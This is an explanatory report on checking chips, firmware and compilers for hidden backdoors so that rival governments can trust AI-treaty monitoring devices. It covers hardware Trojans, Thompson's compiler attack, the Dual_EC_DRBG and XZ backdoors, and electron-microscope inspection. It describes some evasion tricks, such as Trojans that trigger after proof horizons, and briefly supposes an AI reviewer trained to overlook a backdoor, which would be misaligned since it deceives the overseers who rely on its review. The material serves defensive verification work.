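Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every input, whereas testing tries only sample inputs. Engineers might state that the debugging port stays off once the chip has left the factory, or that the signing key can affect the chip's outputs only through signatures. A program then searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers can replay it in simulation. For the key-leaking chip described above, the program would ideally report the secret 64-bit number.

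An attacker could make that search harder by having the chip hash the incoming number and compare the result with a stored hash. Finding the number would then require breaking the hash function. A cruder analysis that only traces where the key can travel would still find the suspicious path, but it would also flag some harmless paths that people would have to sort through.

Circuit size is a more general problem. *TrojanWhisper* (2024), a paper on finding Trojans with language models, lists "state-space explosion" as a limitation of formal methods. A circuit with only 300 one-bit registers has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, possible states. Verification programs reason about large groups of states at once instead of checking each one, but this works much better for a small block than for a whole processor.

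Engineers sometimes settle for a proof that covers a limited number of clock cycles after start-up. A Trojan could evade it by counting cycles and acting after that limit. In a chip running at 350 million cycles per second, a Trojan that triggers at a count of 2<sup>40</sup> would act after about 52 minutes, while a proof of a few hundred cycles covers about the first millionth of a second. Some properties can be proved for any number of cycles, and the team should demand such proofs for the circuits that start the chip and protect its key.

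A proof also covers only the property that someone has stated. Showing that the key can't leak does not show that the chip reports its measurements correctly. The two governments worry about different things, so each should write its own list of properties. A model made of zeros and ones also normally leaves out power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which can leak information, although Flashbots notes that existing tools can use the RTL or netlist to check some defences against such leaks.

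Neither side would need to trust the other's proof software. Many solvers can write out each step of a proof, and each government could write its own, much smaller program to check the steps.

### From source code to gates, and from gates to layout

A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist. To check that the two match, engineers use an equivalence checker, which pairs the registers in the two versions and compares the logic between registers piece by piece. It gives both versions of a piece the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. A solver then determines whether any input can make that gate output 1. If none can, both versions of the piece compute the same function, even if they use different gates.

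This offers good protection against malicious design tools. A synthesis program could insert a Trojan, much as a compiler could insert a backdoor into software, but an independent equivalence checker should detect the added logic. The team then has to trust only the checker. Flashbots names Synopsys and Cadence as the largest suppliers of chip design software. Both are American and their software is closed-source, so China would have reason not to rely on it alone. Each side could run its own checker and accept the netlist only if both checkers approved it.

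The checker's settings create some gaps:

- Engineers usually add scan chains after writing the RTL and tell the checker to ignore test mode, so a Trojan that works only in test mode might pass.
- The checker may treat a bought-in block as a black box and compare only the connections around it.
- If the RTL leaves some behaviour undefined, the synthesis program may choose any behaviour. The checker would accept a harmful choice as correct.

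The team should run the comparison in test mode as well, and review the list of exclusions as carefully as the source code.

A similar comparison checks the layout against the netlist. Software recognises transistors from overlapping shapes in the layout, traces the metal between them, and rebuilds a netlist to compare with the approved one. The software needs the factory's process design kit (PDK), a package of manufacturing rules and ready-drawn gates. The comparison reveals extra gates and altered connections, but it would miss a wire drawn so thin that it fails early, because the wire still connects the right points. Other routine checks look for such physical faults, using limits that the factory chose to catch accidental errors.

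Bought-in blocks are a problem here too, because the design company may have only the outline of a block, while the factory inserts the full drawing just before making the masks. The company's layout is then incomplete, and the team would have to get the merged file from the factory.

Factories generally keep their PDKs secret, which prevents designers from publishing layouts made with them. Flashbots proposes giving a committee of selected verifiers access to the secret files. The committee would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the published netlist and that an image of a chip matches the layout. Flashbots argues that one honest member might be enough, though people would trust the committee less if the factory chose it. Under a treaty, each government could appoint its own members and require all members to agree. Flashbots also considers cryptographic proofs that would reveal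 nothing about the layout, but these might need too much computation.

Commercial chip designers routinely compare netlists and layouts, but they start from their own files. Treaty verifiers may have to reconstruct the layout from images of a finished chip, and imaging introduces errors. Baker and colleagues still list matching a scanned layout to its source code as an open research problem.

### Searching for Trojans automatically

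Expert reviewers are scarce, so researchers have tried to automate their work. Much of this research uses Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) presented a suite of such circuits because the field had no standard way to compare detectors. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) describes Trust-Hub as the de facto standard.

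PEARL, a University of Missouri system described in *IEEE Access* in 2025, prompts a general-purpose language model to judge whether RTL code contains a Trojan. The prompt includes zero, one or a few worked examples, and the model receives no extra training. The model also explains its answer, which would help a joint team because both sides could check the reasoning. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, PEARL reached up to 97% accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with DeepSeek-V2, on circuits from Trust-Hub and the older ISCAS collections. Both models are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

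The benchmark files had been public for years, so the language models may have been trained on them, perhaps along with descriptions of the Trojans. Part of the score could therefore come from memorization, although TechRadar describes these Trojans as unknown to the system.

Even if the 97% figure were accurate, human reviewers would still have work to do. Suppose one of a design's 1,000 modules contains a Trojan, and the detector is right 97% of the time on both clean and infected modules. It would wrongly flag about 30 clean modules, which reviewers could examine. The 3% chance of missing the Trojan is more serious, because an attacker can choose which Trojan to plant. If the detector is public, the attacker can test different versions of the Trojan until the detector misses one.

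*TrojanLoC* reports higher scores. It uses a language model trained on hardware code to convert each module and each line into a list of numbers, then trains classifiers on those numbers. It reached an F1 score of 0.99 for whole modules and up to 0.93 for individual lines. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are Trojans) with recall (the share of Trojans that the detector flags), and a perfect score is 1. Flagging individual lines would help reviewers see where to look.

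The test was much easier than a search for a state's backdoor. GPT-4.1 had inserted the Trojans into about 4,000 public designs, following instructions meant to produce clear malicious patterns. An intelligence service would try to avoid such patterns. About 80% of the designs contained a Trojan, so a program that flagged every design would have an F1 of about 0.89.

*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reused circuits inflate such results. Trust-Hub often contains several copies of the same host circuit with different Trojans, so a detector may be trained on one copy and tested on another. The researchers used 16 netlists from five families of host circuit, with 49,124 gates, 340 of them in Trojans. They kept the detectors' settings fixed and changed only how they separated training data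 from test data. The detectors in the table, random forest and XGBoost, both combine many decision trees.

| What the detector had not seen in training | Random forest: F1 | Random forest: Trojan gates found | XGBoost: F1 | XGBoost: Trojan gates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual test gates | 0.914 | 85% | 0.946 | 94% |
| The whole test netlist | 0.636 | 57% | 0.732 | 73% |
| Any netlist with the same host circuit | 0.460 | 39% | 0.464 | 55% |

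The last row comes closest to the joint team's situation, since a treaty chip would be a new design. In the four families with several versions, all but two of 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version from the same family. Xiao and colleagues caution that five families are too few for a general estimate, and they did not test an industrial design, but the scores fell in every family. The researchers studied gates rather than source code, so their figures do not directly measure how well PEARL or *TrojanLoC* works, though the same question about familiar circuits applies to both.

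Detectors that flag individual gates can raise an overwhelming number of false alarms. An earlier detector by Hasegawa and colleagues found 82.6% of Trojan gates, but *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* calculates that about 95% of the gates the detector flagged were harmless. A reconstruction of that detector, run under new conditions, produced 35 false alarms per 1,000 gates, which would mean 35,000 on a chip with a million gates.

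*The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) calls for tests that model real conditions more closely. The two governments could run such a test themselves. Each would secretly insert Trojans into some copies of the proposed design, and the other would try to identify the altered copies. Until a detector has done well in such a test, the team should use it only to decide which parts of a design people read first, and never to clear a design.

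### Hardening a layout against the factory

An approved layout can still change after it leaves the designers. To add a Trojan, a factory needs empty space for the gates and room for the wires, and the additions must not slow the chip so much that it fails its tests. Flashbots estimates that comparing a 64-bit number with a fixed value takes more than 100 gates. Designers can therefore make insertion harder by leaving less usable space around important circuits.

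In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tested this through a competition set in a modern 7 nm manufacturing process. Four blue teams, with 23 chip designers in total, looked for weaknesses in representative layouts and repaired them. A red team of three experts tried to insert various Trojans and kept developing new methods. The blue teams had to meet commercial standards, with no violations of timing or design rules. Neither side could rely on filler cells, which occupy empty space, or on spare gates for an easy attack or defence.

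Even the most optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the red team could exploit. This is sobering for the joint team, because the defenders knew an attack was coming and had industrial-grade tools. But the competition tested whether a Trojan would fit, and adding one still changes the chip's physical structure. Inspectors would have a chance of finding it by comparing the finished chip with the approved layout. Hardening might help them by forcing the factory to make larger changes to the layout.

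It does nothing against a hostile designer, who can reserve space for a backdoor from the start. It makes most sense for a chip that both sides design together and a less trusted factory makes. Knechtel and colleagues have published their layouts, Trojans and software, so engineers from rival states could repeat the exercise on their own design.

### How far open designs have come

OpenTitan is an open design for a small security chip, led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began commercial production in 2025. Anyone can study its RTL source code for mistakes, but Flashbots classes it as partly open because its layout and some other details remain closed. Keeping these closed lets manufacturers use a better production process than the open ones. For the joint team, this means public review covers the source code but not the last comparison, between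 netlist and layout.

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open root of trust that companies can build into larger processors, including AI chips. The rest of the design of these processors is usually closed.

A fully open layout requires an open PDK. Google and the American factory SkyWater released one, SKY130, in 2020 for a 130 nm process. A team using it can publish everything from the RTL to the layout, so both governments can repeat every comparison without the factory's permission. However, Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much, with 5 to 10 times worse power use or speed, and SKY130's support for on-chip memory is poor. These limits might be acceptable for a chip that only compares two verdicts, but probably not for a network tap that has to hash 100 gigabits per second.

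Commercial incentives also favour secrecy. Flashbots points out that Common Criteria, the standard laboratories use to evaluate most security chips, gives credit for keeping a design confidential. A treaty chip whose full design both sides could read might therefore need its own certification rules.

Baochip-1x, a small general-purpose processor made with 22 nm features, went on sale to the public in 2026. A crowdfunding campaign that ended that March offered it on a $9.50 board. Baochip describes its RTL as "mostly open". People can read most of the source for the circuits that compute, including all of a four-core input and output processor, and can also read the start-up code and operating system. The packaging lets owners look at the silicon with infrared light. The closed parts reportedly include the internal bus framework, the USB transceiver, and analog circuits such as the clock generator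 and voltage regulators. These parts perform no general computation, but the team would still need to see them before approving the chip for a treaty, because data crosses the bus and a manipulated clock or voltage can make a processor skip an instruction.

### The decoy problem

A hostile designer could create the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn of by copying Caliptra faithfully into an AI chip but making the main processor start from other code. Caliptra would measure the approved firmware and sign a correct report while the processor ran the other code.

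To rule this out, the team has to examine the surrounding circuits. The main processor must stay off until the root of trust has checked its firmware. It must then run the copy that was checked, and no other component may be able to alter that copy in between. No other circuit may hold the signing key, and no test mode may bypass these rules. Engineers can state these requirements as formal properties, but to prove them they need the source code of the reset, memory and debugging circuits. Publishing only the source code of the root of trust therefore leaves the hardest part of the check undone. Baker and colleagues list the adoption of open security designs in leading AI chips as a separate challenge from developing those designs.

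A chip may also contain circuits for another product. Baochip-1x shares its silicon with a product from another company, Crossbar, which paid for the masks. During testing, the maker sets fuses that disable Crossbar's features, but the unused circuits remain on every chip. Baochip says openly that this is standard practice in the industry, and there is no sign of malice. A treaty inspector would still have to confirm that the fuses completely disable those circuits and that nothing can reverse the setting. The silicon also comes in two versions, one with fixes for Crossbar's processor, so the inspector would have to know which version each chip should match.

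A separate security chip is easier to check because the team can examine all of it. But it has to control or observe the AI chip, and an AI chip with a second way to start could bypass it. The enclosed guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues partly avoids this problem by routing all of the AI chip's communications through the trusted device.

### What Dual_EC_DRBG showed about published designs

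Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006. It is one of the two public standards that people suspect the US National Security Agency of weakening. Security devices use random numbers to make their keys, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

The standard specified two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, without a convincing explanation of where they came from. Multiplying such a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but working backwards to find the number is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two operations:

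1. It calculates the point *s*Q and outputs most of its x-coordinate as random bits.
2. It calculates the point *s*P and uses its x-coordinate as the next secret number.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The standard version withholds only 16 bits of the x-coordinate, so this person can try the 65,536 possibilities and recover *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives:

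*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The x-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret number, from which this person can predict all later output.

Because the design was public, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, could describe this possibility in 2007, a year after publication. They could not tell from the design whether anyone knew *d*, because calculating it from P and Q is the same infeasible problem. Press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strengthened the suspicion against the National Security Agency. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

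Companies included it in products despite the public warning. The security company RSA used it as the default generator in a popular software toolkit. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the value of Q, apparently to exploit the same weakness.

A chip that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG correctly would pass all the comparisons between versions of its design. The RTL would match the standard, and the netlist and layout would match the RTL. The chip would contain no trigger or extra gate for a Trojan detector to find, because the backdoor would lie in the relationship between two published constants.

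The joint team can guard against this trick by accepting only constants that each side can derive for itself. For example, it could generate Q by repeatedly hashing an agreed sentence until the result gave a valid point, so that nobody would know *d*. The team should also prefer algorithms that cryptographers in both countries have studied for years and that both countries already use to protect their own secrets. Neither precaution rules out a mathematical weakness that only one side has discovered.

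## Checking software and firmware for hidden functions

A chip with a sound design can still run malicious software. A network tap needs firmware to hash packets, and the computers that re-run the prover's work need an operating system. The joint team can read the source code of these programs, but the devices run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. The team therefore has to show that the machine code in the devices matches the source it has read.

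### Thompson's compiler attack

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code contains none.

The attack is possible because programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use an old copy to compile the next one. A compiler can then contain information that is missing from its source. In Thompson's harmless example, the code `\v` stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer first has to write 11 in the compiler's source. After installing that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` into 11. Every later copy of the compiler then contains the number, although it no longer appears in the source.

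An attacker can hide a Trojan in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the login program and makes the compiled version accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
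4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but whenever someone compiles the compiler's source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both additions.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, instead reports that a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. In both accounts, nobody found the Trojan by reading the source.

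Compiling everything at home doesn't help if the compiler is already corrupt. Thompson also warned that an attacker could hide a Trojan in other programs that handle code, or even in a processor's microcode, and that it becomes harder to detect at each lower level.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Each government could compile a monitoring device's firmware in its own laboratory, then compare the hash of its file with the hash of the other government's file and the hash of the firmware in the device. If all three match, the company that supplied the firmware didn't add anything while compiling it.

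Builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may record the time, for example, or tasks that run in parallel may finish in a different order. Developers have to remove each source of variation before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering.

Large projects now routinely check that their software can be reproduced. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now automatically holds back new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) expected some exceptions.

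Debian previously relied on a test that compiled each package twice under different conditions. It has since switched to a service that tries to rebuild the official packages (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The reason, quoted in a correction to Reproducible Builds' January 2026 report, is that what matters is whether anyone can reproduce the files Debian distributes. The joint team likewise has to reproduce the file in the device, since two new builds could match each other and still differ from that file.

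The compiler can be hard to reproduce. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the basic tools in 17 versions of another Linux system, NixOS, from 2017 to 2023. In 12 of them, one or two packages were not reproducible. Until 2021 these included GCC, which compiles much of the system's other software.

Reproducible builds protect against backdoors only if someone has reviewed the source code and the compiler does not insert malicious code. If both governments use the same compiler and it inserts a backdoor, their hashes will match and both copies will contain the backdoor.

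### Diverse double-compiling

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a test for compilers that insert hidden functions into the programs they build. The test uses a second compiler, written by different people, to check the first.

Suppose the team wants to check compiler A. A clean copy would be 100 kilobytes long, but the installed copy may contain a two-kilobyte Trojan of the kind Thompson described. The team also has an unrelated compiler, T, which produces larger code.

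| Step | Result if A is honest | Result if A contains the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| A compiles its own source | 100 KB, identical to A | 102 KB, identical to A |
| T compiles A's source to produce B | 130 KB | 130 KB |
| B compiles A's source to produce C | 100 KB, identical to A | 100 KB, different from A |

The first step shows only that the build is reproducible, and a corrupt compiler passes it. In the second step, T compiles A's source to produce B, which differs greatly from A because T translates code differently. But B follows the instructions in A's source, so when B compiles that source, the result, C, should be exactly what an honest A would produce. The team compares C with A bit by bit because a Trojan could replace existing code without changing the file's length.

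The test assumes that T handles the programming language as A's source requires, that A's source always gives the same output for the same input, and that the team can trust the program that compares the files. T can be slow, and it can have faults or even a backdoor, as long as these don't affect the test. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so people still have to check the source for malicious code. Wheeler formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

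To defeat the test, an attacker would have to put a Trojan with the same effect into T beforehand, usually without knowing which compiler the defender will choose. Wheeler points out that the defender could even write one in secret. This suits rival governments, because each could run the test with its own secret compiler and rely on the result without trusting the other's tools.

They could also build a compiler in stages from a very small program. Malka describes how the developers of Guix, another Linux system, start from a program of 357 bytes. It builds a very simple assembler (a translator for basic machine instructions), which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Engineers from both sides could check the 357 bytes by hand, but they would also have to review the source code for every later stage.

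Wheeler thinks the method could extend to chips in principle. But two good chips differ in small physical ways, so there is no simple equivalent of comparing two files bit by bit.

### What the XZ backdoor showed

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about three years contributing to the project and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, this person released two versions with a backdoor that targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. Anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on an affected machine.

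The backdoor had two parts. Its machine code was in the public repository, hidden in compressed files that looked like the test files a compression program normally needs. The script that extracted the code was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that many Linux projects downloaded and compiled. The script installed the backdoor only when someone was building a package for Debian or for systems that use Fedora's package format.

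Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in XZ after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to XZ. The affected versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux systems.

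Ordinary reproducible builds would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because everyone who compiled the same archive under the same conditions would have got the same backdoor. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) blames poor checking of the differences between release archives and repositories, and proposes making the archives reproducible too. These differences are currently hard to review. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* shows that a later, clean XZ archive had tens of thousands of lines that were not in the repository, including a setup script of 26,434 lines. The post, written by a Debian developer, concludes that a careful engineer could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor. One small clue was a file marked as version 30 when the genuine one was version 3.

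Malka tested a stronger check, which compiles the program once from the archive and once from the repository and compares the results. At first the two builds were identical, even with the malicious archive, because the backdoor didn't activate on NixOS. When he set a variable that made the script detect a Fedora-style build, the file from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The check would therefore have worked on the systems the backdoor targeted, but a team testing under other conditions could have missed it. If Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched.

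Reproducibility also helped after the backdoor was discovered. Patrakov (2024) compared the supposedly infected Arch Linux package with its replacement and found the same machine instructions in both. He concluded that neither package was likely to contain the backdoor.

The joint team can avoid some of these weaknesses by compiling only the files its engineers reviewed, under the exact conditions used for the real device, and by keeping test files out of the build. It should also record how long the device normally takes to do each task, because an unexplained delay exposed the XZ backdoor. A patient agent could still join the project, so engineers from both governments should approve every change to the source code.

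### Using less code

The team can review the source thoroughly only if it is short. If a careful reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, 30,000 lines take 300 hours, while ten million lines take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines and that people have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years.

A monitoring device performs a few fixed tasks, so it doesn't need most of this code, such as a graphical interface, drivers for thousands of products or elaborate ways of sharing resources between users. If the prover's own software has to run on the same machine, it can be separated from the monitoring software by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. A hypervisor can keep these machines isolated even if an attacker controls the operating system inside one of them.

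Baker and colleagues say that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code. A security expert they interviewed was confident that one such as KVM would be suitable for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. That confidence may be too high for KVM, because it runs as part of the Linux kernel and the team would have to trust the kernel as well.

seL4 is a better model. It is a small kernel, the core part of an operating system, which controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. It was possible partly because seL4 leaves drivers, file systems and most other functions to separate programs, which the proof doesn't cover.

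The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, some hand-written low-level code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the machine code for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumes that the hardware is correct. If a chip had a hidden circuit that switched off memory protection when it received a certain number, an attacker could take over seL4 even though the proof was still valid. The joint team can therefore rely on a proof of the software only as far as it can rely on its inspection of the chip.

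### Secure boot, and why firmware can lie

Once the team has approved the software, it has to make sure the device runs it. Secure boot typically does this in four steps:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs the boot ROM, the chip's permanent start-up code.
2. The boot ROM loads the next program and checks its signature with a public key that is also fixed in the chip.
3. It compares the program's version number with a counter that can only go up, so that nobody can reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw.
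4. If either check fails, the chip stops. Otherwise it runs the program, which checks the next one in the same way.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved the software. The verifier also needs attestation to learn which approved version is running. Signatures and attestation are reliable only if the boot ROM and the circuits are sound, nobody has stolen the keys, and the approved software has no flaw that would let an attacker take control after start-up.

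Secure boot also has to stay switched on. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often lets its owner disable it, and that some manufacturers' attempts to remove this option had exploitable flaws. They suggest a counter that increases with every clock cycle the chip runs without signed firmware. The verifier could also demand attestations at random moments and allow very little time to answer, although this may not be possible if the device must stay disconnected from outside networks.

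The weakest point is the first program to run, the boot ROM, because no earlier program measures it. A malicious boot ROM could start malicious firmware and report the hash of the approved version, which is not secret. The chip would then sign this false report with its genuine key. Baker and colleagues compare this to Thompson's compiler, because in both cases the program that should reveal the Trojan hides it. Attestation would still detect changes to later firmware by an attacker who couldn't alter the boot ROM.

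Inspectors therefore need to read the firmware without relying on the device. If the firmware is in a separate memory chip, they can switch the device off, remove the chip and read it with their own equipment. A boot ROM inside the processor is harder to check and may require imaging the memory under a microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting this work to the first program that runs at start-up.

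### Signing keys and reference measurements

If the verifier distrusts the designer, it can't let the designer alone control the key that approves firmware updates. But giving the key to the verifier would alarm the prover, which might then lose control of its own hardware.

It is probably best to require both governments to sign each firmware version, so that neither can change the firmware alone. But either could then block an urgent repair, so the treaty should set a deadline for reviewing updates and specify what happens in the meantime to a device with a known flaw. Each government should also be able to withdraw its approval of a version. Withdrawal should invalidate the device's reports but not shut the device down, since that would create the off switch the prover fears.

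Many existing chips have the designer's key permanently built in. For these, the team would have to rely on attestation to show that someone had installed an unapproved update.

The device also needs a private key to sign its reports. The chip should generate this key itself, so the factory never has a copy, and both sides should record the matching public key when they install the device. Generating the key requires a sound source of random numbers, which Dual_EC_DRBG failed to provide.

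Attestation also requires reference measurements, the hashes the verifier expects to see. For open firmware, both governments can compile the source themselves and agree on the hash. This is harder if the prover keeps part of the start-up software secret. In that case, the joint emulation that Baker and colleagues propose could run under Confidential Computing, and the verifier would receive only the resulting hashes.

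This is circular, because Confidential Computing depends on a root of trust too. Baker and colleagues accept that such a system is secure only if the verifier already has other reasons to trust its hardware. The two sides could instead use a small computer that both have inspected and guard together. Even then, a matching hash would show only that the secret code hadn't changed since the emulation, not that it was harmless, so the monitoring programs should be open to both sides.

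### Repairing flaws, and how AI changes the search for them

Reviewers will miss some flaws, so the team needs to know in advance how it could repair each part of the device. Baker and colleagues describe options for each layer, but consider many of them technically ambitious.

| Layer | How to confirm that the device uses the approved design | What to do about a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Application, operating system and hypervisor | Secure boot and a secure compiler | Update the software or revoke its key |
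| Firmware | Secure boot, with physical inspection of the start-up code | Update it if possible; otherwise treat it as a hardware flaw |
| Hardware | Inspect a random sample of chips, oversee manufacturing, or both | Stop using the chip, revoke its key, or rely on other forms of verification |

They recommend looking for flaws in all three layers with formal proofs of narrow designs, ordinary tests, and red teaming, in which experts attack the system.

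AI could make much of this work easier. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that it could help find vulnerabilities and reduce the labour of formal verification, and AI systems have since improved at both. Optimized by Otto suggests giving a language model a list of the differences between two versions of a program and asking which changes look like a backdoor. As with the automatic Trojan detectors for chip designs, this can help people decide what to read first, but it can't show that the code has no backdoor, because malicious code can look like ordinary setup code, as the XZ script did.

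AI-written proofs are easier to trust than AI-written reviews because each government can check a proof with its own small program, as it can with proofs about circuits. People still have to decide whether the theorem states what the treaty requires.

Before installation, AI should help the joint team more than an attacker. The code is short and doesn't change during the review, and both governments can search it for months and repair what they find. After installation, the advantage may shift to the attacker, who could use a newer AI system to find a flaw that everyone had missed and exploit it while the two governments were still reviewing the repair. This is another reason to keep the code small and to agree on a fast procedure for updates.

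AI could also favour one government over the other. The side with the better system might find a flaw and keep it secret for later use. Neither side could rely on its rival's system for the review, since the rival could have trained it to overlook a particular backdoor. Each government should use its own AI, and the side with the weaker system could also ask allies or independent researchers to search, provided they have access to the source code.

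## Comparing a finished chip with its design under an electron microscope

Once the joint team has approved a layout and its firmware, it has to check that the chip the factory made matches the layout. Careful design can't guarantee a match, since the red team in the competition run by Knechtel and colleagues still found room for Trojans in hardened layouts. Testing the chip's behaviour may not reveal a Trojan that waits for a rare trigger, so engineers have to inspect the circuits directly.

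The team's main instrument is the scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a fine beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. It can resolve features only a few nanometres wide, far smaller than an ordinary light microscope can. But the circuits lie between silicon and layers of metal wiring, and exposing them destroys the chip, so the team can inspect only a sample of the chips and not the ones it installs.

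### From a packaged chip to a list of mismatches

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware, including the usual ways to prepare and image a chip. When the inspectors already have a layout, the work has six steps:

1. **Unpack the chip.** Technicians dissolve a plastic package with acid or mill off a metal lid. They often cut through a spare chip first to learn how thick each layer is and what it contains.
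2. **Remove layers.** They polish the surface, etch it with chemicals or bombard it with ions until they reach the layer they want. The surface has to stay flat, because going too deep on one side destroys part of the next layer. To see only the transistors, they can remove the silicon from the back and leave the wiring in place.
3. **Take the pictures.** The microscope covers a tiny area at a time, so it takes thousands of overlapping images.
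4. **Stitch and align them.** Software joins the images where they overlap, then fits the result to the coordinates in the layout file. Small errors can stretch or tilt the joined picture, so the software also has to correct its shape.
5. **Compare.** Software cuts out the picture of each standard cell, a ready-drawn gate or other small circuit that designers place many times. It checks whether the picture shows the cell that the layout puts there.
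6. **Examine each mismatch.** A person decides whether a flagged cell shows dust, damage from the preparation or a real change. If the picture is unclear, the team has to look at the same place on another chip.

Technicians can't undo a mistake in the second step. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip.

### A blind test on four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few open tests of this method. The researchers used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Nobody could add a Trojan to the finished chips, so Moos, as the red team, altered the design files instead. To the blue team, the resulting differences looked like changes made by the factory.

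The red team made ten changes to each chip's design file at random positions. In four places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a logic cell. In the other six, it showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip. The 40 changes across the four chips affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells, and the blue team didn't know what the changes were or where they had been made.

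The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back and imaged the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Logic cells have vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, so the software searched for these dots where the design file showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another on the same chip that had the same label. It compared the whole images first and, where necessary, the via patterns.

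| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
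| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Computer analysis | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one per 6,600 cells. One person could review that many images in a day or two.

All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where the images were noisier. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers suggested working in a clean room, using a microscope designed for chips and improving the software.

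The test assumed that the layout contained no backdoor and that only the factory, or someone handling the chips in transit, might tamper with them. A backdoor already in the layout would have produced no mismatch. The changes also affected whole standard cells, and the blue team imaged only the layer containing those cells, so it couldn't have seen a change in the wiring above. Because the software took its reference pictures from the chip under test, it could miss a replacement that affected every cell with a given label.

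The test was harder than a real inspection in one respect, because a working Trojan usually needs several altered cells and inspectors have to find only one. If each replaced cell had an even chance of going undetected, as on the 28 nm chip, five would all go undetected about 3% of the time. But this estimate assumes that the attacker picks replacements at random, as the red team did.

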